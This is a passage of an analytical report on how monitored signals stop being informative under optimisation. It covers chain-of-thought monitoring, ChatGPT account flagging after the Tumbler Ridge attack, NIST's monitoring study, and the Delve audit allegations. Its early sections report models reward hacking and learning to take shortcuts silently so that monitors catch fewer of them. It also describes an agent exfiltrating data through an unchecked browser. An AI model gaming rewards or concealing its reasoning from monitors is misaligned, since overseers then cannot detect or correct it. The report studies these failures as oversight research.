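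The last row uses Google's further finding that features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The solutions are better evidence about the total than the vocabulary is, because a model can change its wording without changing what it does. The total therefore probably rose, but not necessarily by 26 per cent, since honest solutions can have some of the same features. If it did rise by that much, open shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, and the model must have written less about each shortcut it took, or less about shortcuts it considered and rejected.

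In a similar run where the reasoning was not visible, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although one pair of runs cannot rule out chance. This doesn't mean the penalty made the model cheat more, because ordinary training on a task can also teach a model to cheat. In the OpenAI research that Naru News describes, penalising another model's reasoning did make its tricks less common, but the model kept using them and stopped mentioning them in its reasoning.

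### How pressure weakens a signal

At first, a model's written reasoning is informative because the model uses it to work through the task, and its reward doesn't depend on how a monitor rates the text. If training then penalises mentions of shortcuts, a response can avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking one without mentioning it. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whichever way they avoided the penalty.

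Suppose a model works honestly in 60 per cent of its attempts, takes a shortcut openly in 36 per cent and takes one silently in 4 per cent. Honest attempts pass the task's tests half the time and earn 0.5 points on average. Shortcuts pass 90 per cent of the time, so silent ones earn 0.9 on average, while open ones earn 0.3 because mentioning a shortcut carries a penalty of 0.6. Suppose also that in each round of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its average reward. Real training is messier, but it pushes in the same direction.

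| | Honest | Open shortcuts | Silent shortcuts | Share of shortcuts the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% | 90% |
| Round 1 | 67.6% | 24.3% | 8.1% | 75% |
| Round 2 | 69.8% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 50% |
| Round 3 | 65.9% | 8.5% | 25.6% | 25% |

A developer who counts only open shortcuts sees them fall steadily, from 36 per cent of attempts to 8.5 per cent. For the first two rounds the model does improve, because open shortcuts fall faster than silent ones rise. Then the total number of shortcuts starts to rise while open ones keep falling. After a fourth round, shortcuts make up 44 per cent of attempts, more than at the start, and the monitor catches one in ten of them.

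Without the penalty, the same calculation gives a model that cheats in about 87 per cent of attempts after four rounds, so the penalty does reduce cheating. But the developer is better informed without it. If the monitor flags 79 per cent of attempts, the developer can easily see that the task's tests reward cheating and need repair. With the penalty, the monitor flags only about 4 per cent, so the developer may release the model.

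This is Goodhart's law operating inside a training run. It can happen without the model intending any deception, as long as the model already takes some shortcuts without mentioning them and training rewards the shortcuts. Most of the argument about which training pressures make a trait more common has been qualitative, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring them.

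User ratings can become less informative in the same way. While flattering answers are rare, most answers that get a thumbs-up do so because they are helpful. Once a model is trained to get thumbs-ups, it gives more flattering answers as well as more helpful ones, so a thumbs-up becomes weaker evidence that an answer was helpful.

### Intended and unintended targets

OpenAI wanted users to like its model, so it chose to train on their ratings. Its mistake was to give the ratings too much influence and to have no separate check. Google trained on a model's reasoning by accident. Dragan and Popa cite that run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

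Long quotes a stricter rule from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, which is that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. The rule suits written reasoning, which a developer can leave out of the reward and keep for monitoring. It helps less with user approval, because a company that sells a chatbot can hardly ignore whether people like it.

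A model's reasoning can affect its reward even when developers intend to leave it out. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an accident at OpenAI in which some of the language models that graded responses during training could read the reasoning of the models they were grading. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a similar error affected about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least Anthropic's second such accident. Developers can catch these errors by inspecting what the graders receive.

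### When an optimised signal stays useful

Training on a signal does not always ruin it. After OpenAI accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to graders during training, its analysis included evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models through their reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. One possible explanation is that the pressure on the reasoning was much weaker than a direct penalty, because a grader that can read the reasoning does not necessarily penalise what it reads.

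The GPT-4o case also supports the reply. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The main reward signal had kept sycophancy in check, and OpenAI was training the model on that signal too. Researchers also competed for years to improve their ImageNet scores without making the benchmark's ranking of image-recognition systems much less reliable.

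A signal is most likely to keep tracking a property when the easiest way to improve the signal is to improve the property. Better tests for the task can make this the case. In the example above, if the tests caught enough shortcuts that fewer than 50 per cent of them passed, silent shortcuts would become rarer relative to honest work in every round. The monitor's reading would then improve because the behaviour had improved. Another signal can have the same effect if it penalises the unwanted way of scoring well, as OpenAI's main reward signal did with flattery until the other changes weakened it.

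It also matters how easily the model can change the signal without changing its behaviour. A model can hide a plan to cheat more easily if it can cheat without writing the plan down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) concludes from two admittedly imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

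Developers therefore need to keep checking the signal against something that training does not reward. Google could count silent shortcuts only because it could recognise shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention. A developer could have engineers inspect a few hundred solutions for shortcuts before each release. If they find 40 at each of two releases, and the monitor flagged 36 of them the first time but only 20 the second, it has gone from working well to missing half, even though the lower count looks like an improvement. The inspection will also gradually become less useful if the developer retrains the model until it passes, because the training then targets the inspectors' verdict too.

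## Monitoring without the power or duty to act

An accurate signal protects people only if someone acts on it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, six of them at a school.

Monitoring means observing and recording what a system does, including how people use it. Governance means that someone has the authority, the duty and the practical means to change or stop the system's behavior. People easily mistake monitoring for governance because a visitor who sees a dashboard can't tell whether anyone has to respond to it.

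### What OpenAI detected and decided

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled the user's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). After the automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account. It did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

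The user also had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed this account. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave the details to the police.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police about the first account. OpenAI itself has said that it considered notifying them, according to the Associated Press (2026).

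That debate is now the subject of lawsuits. Families who sued in April 2026 allege that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management only closed the account (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that investigators had judged the threat credible and that the team in charge of public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. He says that the investigators report to him, that the head of that team had no part in the decision, and that public relations played no role. In the statements Bond quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

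OpenAI has asked the American judge to send the lawsuits to Canada, where most of the witnesses are, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

### Five steps from detection to effect

For monitoring to prevent harm, five things have to happen, and a failure at any of them can undo the rest.

| Step | What it requires | The Tumbler Ridge account |
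|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something notices a possible problem | OpenAI's automated system flagged the account |
| Review | Someone judges what the flag means | Staff examined the case and found a violation |
| Rule for action | A criterion links the judgement to a response | A violation could lead to a ban; a referral required credible and imminent planning |
| Authority to act | Someone with the power to respond takes the decision | OpenAI banned the account; the two sides disagree about who decided against a referral |
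| Effect | The response changes what happens | The user had a second account, and the police received no warning |

A dashboard that counts flagged accounts measures only detection. One that also counted reviews and bans would still have recorded this case as a success, since OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account. That would have been a false pass, because the ban was supposed to end the user's access to ChatGPT and didn't.

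The lawsuits matter for prevention as well as blame because OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about which step failed. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a threshold that was too high, and the remedy is a better rule. If the plaintiffs are right, the people who had read the conversations wanted to call the police but lacked the authority, and a better rule would not have helped much if somebody else could overrule them.

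Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police would have had to go through a similar sequence of steps: read the report, assess it, find legal grounds to act, and then act effectively. Eight months' warning would have given officers time, but they might still not have had enough evidence.

OpenAI had the power to call the police but set its own threshold for doing so. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case exposes the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The lawsuits would in effect establish such a duty after the event. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, California has imposed a related duty on psychotherapists,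 who must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Unlike a therapist, however, OpenAI's reviewers did not know the person they were judging and had only text to go on.

### What changed afterwards

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The change corrects the mistake of treating a proxy, a detailed plan in a chat, as the danger itself. Such a plan is good evidence of danger, but its absence is weak evidence of safety, since people have no reason to tell a chatbot everything they intend.

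OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and so before the attack. If the looser criteria were in force by the winter, OpenAI could have applied them to the previous summer's bans, which would have given it a second chance to find this account. O'Leary does not mention such a search. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds the automated system uses.

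In October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. The count is evidence that OpenAI now uses its authority, but it doesn't show what effect the referrals had. To judge the new policy, an outsider would need to know how quickly OpenAI made the referrals, how many of them the police found worth pursuing, and how many violent users the company never referred.

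The same announcement included milder responses. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused, and OpenAI plans to let it end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. These measures let the company act on cases that worry its staff but don't warrant involving the police.

Governments have mostly responded with demands and lawsuits. The Government of British Columbia (2026) hired lawyers in California in July, and by late September it was suing OpenAI there for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province also asked the federal government for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Federal ministers had questioned OpenAI in February. In September Ottawa said a journalist's report on the attacker's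 chats raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). The journalist had found that ChatGPT taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards.

### Other complaints about flags

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that the company's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that nobody intervened or ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, saying that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. No court had ruled on either account by then.

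According to the parents, OpenAI detected the danger to their son but did not act on it. OpenAI says the chatbot did respond, but a suggestion from a chatbot is a much weaker response than a person who can contact a parent. We can't determine from the number of flags or suggestions whether anything OpenAI did reduced the danger to him.

In another case, a court supplied the authority to act. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman's complaint that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged and deactivated his account in August 2025. Her lawyers said a San Francisco judge took less than one business day to do what OpenAI had refused to do for months.

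### What NIST found

These cases involve one company, but organisations that monitor other AI systems describe similar gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 experts from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) presents the results. It reports broad agreement that developers need to monitor systems after release, because earlier tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in use, and it finds that the methods, and even the vocabulary, are immature.

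Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories by what it is meant to check:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
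| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

A good result in one category is poor evidence about another. A chatbot can answer every request promptly, and so do well on operational monitoring, while it helps someone plan a crime.

Participants described problems at every step. Detection is hard to check because the correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Human reviewers may not keep up as a system gains users. Some participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, and one said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly. Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Some harms emerge so slowly that only long-term tracking could show whether a response had worked.

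Several obstacles are not technical. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Participants said that many organisations do not look for violations of their terms of service. Rao and colleagues cite Kevin Klyman's finding that developers publish little about how they respond to the violations they detect.

The study catalogues concerns drawn from anonymous notes and published papers. It does not measure how common each problem is or how often monitors raise false alarms. It is still good evidence that people who do this work have not settled who acts, since they raised the question themselves.

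### The cost of acting on every flag

False alarms make it impractical to require a response to every flag. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and 50 of them discuss an attack that they will attempt within a year. A detector catches 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It therefore flags 45 future attackers and about 500,000 other people. If the company reported them all to the police, about one report in 11,000 would concern a real attacker, and the police would soon stop reading the reports.

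Human review could remove most of the false flags. At ten minutes a case, about 50 full-time staff could examine all the flags in a year. If they dismissed 99.9 per cent of the false ones and kept 80 per cent of the real ones, the police would receive 36 real cases and about 500 false ones, or one real case in 15. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might be able to afford to review every flag and still need a strict rule for referrals. A strict rule also misses some attackers. In this example, the detector missed five and the reviewers dismissed nine more, and a lower threshold would have caught some of them.

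Lowering the threshold means strangers pass more private conversations to the police. A novelist or a frightened teenager might then have to explain a chat to an armed officer. People who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would remove both the warning signs and the chance to direct them to help. Participants at NIST's workshops also worried about invading users' privacy. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and activity details in a monitoring record can identify someone even without a name.

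The right threshold therefore depends on the response. A company can reasonably stop giving a user information about weapons on much weaker evidence than it would need to call the police, because a mistaken refusal harms the user far less than a mistaken police report.

### Can a monitor govern?

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, complains that AI governance often ends with a report. An organisation may discover that a system treats one group of people badly, yet have no procedure for restricting its use or deciding when it is fit to use again.

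McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that observation is not governance. A monitor can detect a violation after it has happened, but it can prevent one only if it has the authority and the mechanism to block the system's actions. McCann says it is then "no longer a monitor" but a "governance boundary".

The distinction helps a buyer ask whether a product sold as AI governance can stop anything. But it also means that monitoring fails partly by definition, because McCann reclassifies any monitor that can block an action. And it leaves no obvious place for tools in between, such as the red alerts in Penda's clinics. These blocked nothing by themselves, yet clinicians who received them made fewer errors.

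McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, wants developers to build systems in which a program can act on the world only by submitting a request to a single checkpoint, which approves or refuses it. He gives the example of an AI agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive information, but nobody checks its browser. The agent retrieves sensitive data, writes it into a web address and sends it out through the browser. With a single checkpoint, the browser's request would also need approval.

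The design usefully closes the unwatched route, but the checkpoint still has to detect that the web address contains sensitive data. If it only checks whether the agent has permission to use the browser, it will approve the request. McCann acknowledges that his design enforces bad policies as reliably as good ones. The design would have helped little in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI could already close the account and the difficulty was deciding what the conversations meant. The attack took place outside any system OpenAI could control.

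McCann also calculates that gaps in monitoring quickly become serious. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways a system can act, and each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of going unobserved, the chance that at least one of *n* actions goes unobserved is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 per cent for 100 actions and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. However, most unobserved actions are harmless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to go unobserved, the chance of an unobserved harmful action among 1,000 is only about 0.1 per cent. The risk is much greater if an attacker knows where the gap is, because the attacker can then send every harmful action through it.

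The best argument for monitoring is that nobody can govern a system without seeing what it does. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), who are promoting their own monitoring product, accept that recording what a system does will not enforce any rule. But they argue that enforcement is impossible without the record, because a regulator would have no proof of a violation. Monitoring also exposes bad rules. OpenAI could conclude that its threshold had been too high only because it had detected the account and kept a record of its decision. Anthropic searched old transcripts and learned that its models had attacked real companies, though by then it was months too late to stop the attacks.

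In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes connecting the record to action. Under her "governance from metrics", an operator measures compliance continuously while a system is in use, instead of relying on occasional audits. Language models act as judges and score each response against criteria such as privacy and transparency, and a person decides when the judges disagree. A person also has to approve a model before it goes into service, and the software suspends the model automatically if its score falls below a set level.

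This is more than a dashboard because it includes a rule and the means to enforce it, but its weakness is the score. Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 examples, each with four yes-or-no questions whose answers she had set in advance. Averaged over three question orders, the judges matched her answers between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. If the best judge's errors were independent, it would answer all four questions correctly for fewer than a quarter of the examples.

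In a separate test, the worst judge's explanations were consistent with its scores 92.7 per cent of the time, so an operator who read them would probably find them convincing. Dussert calls this judge "eloquent-but-wrong". A panel that used the best judge for each criterion reached 72.6 per cent, but she chose the judges using the same examples she used to score the panel, so the result overstates how well it would do on new ones. The margins of error are also wide because there were so few examples, and larger models may do better.

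The compliance score could therefore become another proxy that people mistake for the property, and choosing or training models to raise the score could make it a worse proxy, as happened with OpenAI's user ratings. For this reason, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators should treat monitoring after release as an instrument that can itself become less reliable.

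Calling in a person when the judges disagree helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Dussert found that when she asked small models for a plain true or false, they tended to answer "compliant" whatever the response contained. She changed the instructions to reduce this bias, but any bias the judges still share will lead them to agree on wrong answers, and nobody will be asked to review those responses. An operator could catch some of these cases by having people check a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree, and could give those people the power to suspend the model.

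## Security certificates and developer audits: the Delve case

A company that buys software can rarely monitor the supplier's systems itself, so it asks for evidence that somebody independent has examined them, usually an audit report or a certificate. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain these documents, of faking much of the work behind them. Delve denies this. One of its customers was LiteLLM, an AI software project. Also in March, attackers inserted password-stealing code into LiteLLM's software.

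### What the documents state

American buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm issues under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report is about one company's controls, the measures it takes to protect a system, such as having a second engineer approve every software release. According to TechInformed, the AICPA lists five categories that the controls can relate to: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which others to add.

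A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. For the rule about releases, a Type I auditor confirms that the company has set up the approval step. A Type II auditor also picks some releases from the period and checks who approved them.

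The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards, and certification bodies check whether companies meet them. An ISO 27001 certificate states that a company's management of information security conforms to that standard, and an ISO 42001 certificate does the same for its management of AI.

| Document | What the third party examined | Time it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of the controls for a described system | One date |
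| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of those controls | A past period |
| ISO 27001 | Management of information security, for stated activities and sites | Usually valid for three years, with yearly checks |
| ISO 42001 | Management of AI, for stated activities and sites | Usually valid for three years, with yearly checks |

An ISO 42001 auditor asks, for example, whether the company has made someone responsible for its AI systems and has assessed their risks. A company can do both and still sell a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

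A company can receive a clean Type II report even if its controls sometimes failed. Suppose a company made 500 releases during the period and ten of them skipped the second approval. An auditor who examines 25 releases at random will miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Auditors know this and promise only "reasonable assurance" in their opinions.

A Type II report also covers only a fixed period. Suppose the period runs from 1 April to 30 September 2025, and the auditor correctly finds that two engineers approved every release. On 1 October, the company starts letting engineers release software alone. The auditor signs an accurate report in November. The company puts a SOC 2 badge on its website and leaves it there until the next report arrives a year later. Throughout that year, customers see a badge based partly on a rule the company has dropped. A buyer can ask for a "bridge letter"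 confirming that nothing important has changed since the period ended, but the company writes that letter itself.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and investors soon valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve promised to use AI to get companies through audits in days. In December 2025, someone sent several hundred of its customers an unsigned email saying that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been publicly accessible. On 19 March 2026, someone who worked for one of those customers published an investigation under a pseudonym.

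In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company Delve gave customers ready-made evidence to accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Before a customer had done any work, Delve's software allegedly offered it a public "trust page" listing the customer's security measures. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and sent them to firms that signed without checking.

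The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, most or all of them drafts. DeepDelver found the same clumsy sentence about "an Endpoint Security Solution" in 493 of them. DeepDelver was searching for single sentences, so the finding does not mean that 493 whole reports were identical. The sentence comes from the system description, which the audited company is supposed to write, often with a template. Delve has attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc., and that explanation is plausible for this sentence.

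It is less convincing for the part of the report that describes the tests, which only the auditor may write. DeepDelver counted 259 Type II reports and says they all contained the same tests and results. All 259 stated, with the same word missing, that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none. They also stated that the company had made no significant changes to people's roles and had lost no customers.

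If nine in ten companies lose no customers during such a period, and the companies are independent, the chance that all 259 lost none is about one in 700 billion. Even if 99 in 100 lose none, the chance is only about 7 per cent. The statements almost certainly came from a template rather than 259 separate examinations.

But a draft can contain placeholder results that an auditor later replaces with real ones, so the drafts need to be compared with the final reports. DeepDelver did this for one company, Ziina, and found that the audit firm had added only a digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet, which anyone with access to enough of the final reports could check. If it is true, it is strong evidence that the auditors reported tests they had not done.

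DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99 per cent of Delve's customers in the previous six months went through one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001. Delve described its auditors as American, but DeepDelver says that these two firms worked from India and had little more than postal addresses in the United States. If that is true, Delve misled its customers about who was examining them. Their location would not show that the examinations were bad, since a competent auditor can work from India. The drafts are better evidence of the examinations' quality. According to DeepDelver, they already contained Accorp's licence number beside the conclusion, and one with a different firm's name on the cover also had Accorp's number.

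### Delve's reply and what followed

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had told customers in an email after the leak that the claims were false and that their audit reports were valid. He confirmed that a document with links to draft reports had become public, which he attributed to human error. The day after DeepDelver's article appeared, Delve said that it did not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issued all final reports, and that customers could bring their own auditor. Infinity Compliance (2026) also quotes Delve as saying, "We have never signed an audit report". That could be true even if DeepDelver is right, because the allegation is that Delve wrote the conclusions and other firms signed them.

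On 24 March Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the allegations against Delve "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said they relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. According to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP, Delve also said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network, and Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve thus admitted that some auditors were poor, but not that anyone had fabricated evidence. Even this limited admission is hard to reconcile with Kaushik's assurance that customers' compliance reports were valid, unless none of those customers had used the firms that Delve removed.

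Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to rivals. ComplianceHub describes a lawsuit, *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io*, that names both Delve and LiteLLM's maker, Berrie AI, as defendants. It is one of five suits over a data breach at Mercor, which hires people to help train AI models. According to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, the plaintiffs say that a "whistleblower" exposed misconduct at Delve, so on this point they seem to be repeating DeepDelver's allegations rather than independently confirming them. No prosecutor or government regulator appears to have announced charges against Delve.

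### LiteLLM's certificates

LiteLLM lets developers connect to more than 100 AI models through a single tool. On 24 March, five days after DeepDelver's article, attackers published two malicious versions of it that collected passwords and the keys to cloud accounts. They published them on PyPI, the public site programmers use to install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. The next day LiteLLM's website still displayed its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, and TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by* (2026) reported that the company had used Delve to get them.

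An honest audit could have missed the weakness that the attackers exploited at LiteLLM, so the breach does not by itself show that the certificates were worthless. The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that they had already compromised and that LiteLLM ran as part of preparing its releases. LiteLLM had not fixed the scanner's version, and it kept its publishing credentials in the environment where its tools ran. A careful auditor might have objected to this, but SOC 2 auditors test a list of controls drawn up by the company, and they check only samples.

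The report may also have covered a different system. LiteLLM said the attack did not affect its cloud service, so a report on the cloud service alone could have been accurate. The report may instead have been old. LiteLLM's documentation from spring 2025 gives 15 April as the expected date for its Type II report. If that report arrived on time and was still the latest one, the period it covered had ended more than 11 months before the attack. The breach could therefore have happened whether the report was false, narrow, old or sound.

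LiteLLM then got new certificates. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia (2026) announced that the company would recertify with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. On 8 September, LiteLLM published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which said that an independent auditor had validated the result. On 21 October, the company's release system published another malicious version, even though the company had strengthened its security after March.

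This second attack is better evidence about the limits of SOC 2, because the new report does not depend on Delve. It shows that a company can obtain a new report from an independent auditor and suffer a serious compromise within weeks. The announcement does not specify the period the report covers or whether the auditor examined the release system. We also can't tell from two attacks on one company whether SOC 2 reduces breaches. That would require comparing many companies that have reports with similar companies that don't.

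The October attack also defeated another common check, the digital signatures that developers add to software so that users can confirm where it came from. LiteLLM explained afterwards that its own system had built and signed the malicious version. A valid signature would have correctly identified LiteLLM's release system as the source, but would not have shown that the software was safe to install.

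### False, too narrow or out of date

A certificate can mislead a buyer because it is false, because the buyer reads it too broadly, or because the facts have changed since the audit, and each problem needs a different check.

| Problem | Example | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate is false | An auditor reports tests that nobody carried out | Verify the auditor's licence and ask to see evidence of the tests |
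| The certificate is true but does not cover the buyer's question | A buyer takes a report on security as evidence about privacy | Read which system and criteria the auditor examined |
| The certificate is true but out of date | The company drops its approval rule on 1 October | Check the dates and ask what has changed |

Only a false certificate can be fraud, and only if somebody knew it was false, since an honest auditor can make a mistake. In the other two cases the auditor has done nothing wrong, although a seller may be happy to let the buyer misunderstand.

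Customers can easily read too much into an audit report, especially when the seller shortens it to a badge. LLM Gateway, which passes customers' requests on to language models, announces that it is "SOC 2 Type II compliant". Further down, it says the audit covered security, availability and confidentiality. It does not list privacy, which might matter most to a customer who sends personal details through the service. LLM Gateway has disclosed the audit's scope, but a customer has to know that privacy is a separate category to notice that it is missing.

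Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. If Delve's customers had all chosen their own auditors, some would still have displayed badges based on old audits. Certificates that expire automatically would help with old audits but wouldn't stop a dishonest auditor, who could sign a new false report every year.

### Why few people looked behind the document

Startups often seek a SOC 2 report because a customer has asked for one. During New York's technology week in June 2026, Scytale, another company that sells compliance services, advertised with the message "your prospect just asked for SOC 2, and you don't have it" (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). A startup in this position wants the report quickly and cheaply, and may not care much whether the audit finds its weaknesses.

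DeepDelver's company fits this description. It paid $6,000, down from an opening offer of $15,000, for help with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and for a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole price had gone to the penetration test, the rate would have been only $30 an hour. DeepDelver admits that there were many warning signs and that the company just wanted to get the job done.

Delve's customer list reassured DeepDelver, who reasoned that if Delve was good enough for Lovable, it must be doing something right. But according to the same investigation, Lovable's report came from a different audit firm, Prescient, so even a sound audit of Lovable would have been little evidence about the audit DeepDelver's company would get. DeepDelver had used Lovable's decision to hire Delve as a proxy for the quality of Delve's work. Customers who relied on one another in this way could all be reassured without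 anyone having checked Delve's work.

DeepDelver says that quite a few large buyers never looked at the supplier's report and just ticked a box. This can be reasonable for the employee. If a company has 200 suppliers, and reading each report and asking questions about it takes four hours, checking them all takes 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and a well-made forgery might still get through. If attackers later break into a supplier, the employee can show that he collected the right document. The people whose data the attackers steal usually had no part in the decision.

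Buyers have some reason to be careful, because IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability. But that risk is distant for the employee who has to sign a contract this week.

Some stricter buyers sent DeepDelver's company detailed questionnaires and asked for the penetration test report, which did not exist because Delve had allegedly said that an automatic scan was enough. The company lost several deals. Asking for one underlying document had exposed a problem that the SOC 2 report had not. DeepDelver also admits that the company had sent buyers false answers generated by Delve's software and kept quiet about it. This admission makes the account somewhat more credible, because people rarely invent admissions that embarrass them, but the company's conduct also gives DeepDelver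 a motive to blame Delve as much as possible.

Auditors have their own reasons not to examine a company too closely. The company usually pays them and can choose another auditor next year. If a platform like Delve sends an auditor hundreds of customers, the auditor risks losing all of them by being strict. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* argues that software platforms should not choose their customers' auditors. Boulay, an audit firm, would benefit if customers followed this advice, but the conflict of interest it describes is real.

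Low prices make thorough work harder still. DeepDelver says a director of Gradient offered to arrange both a SOC 2 and an ISO 27001 audit for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for under 20 hours of work across both audits. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver stresses that he has not verified the allegations but blames the wider market for turning SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise". The incentives support his view. A buyer who never opens the report will pay no more for a supplier with a thorough audit, so the supplier has little reason to pay for one.

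### Audits of frontier AI developers

Lawmakers now want similar audits for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require them (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they will manage catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply.

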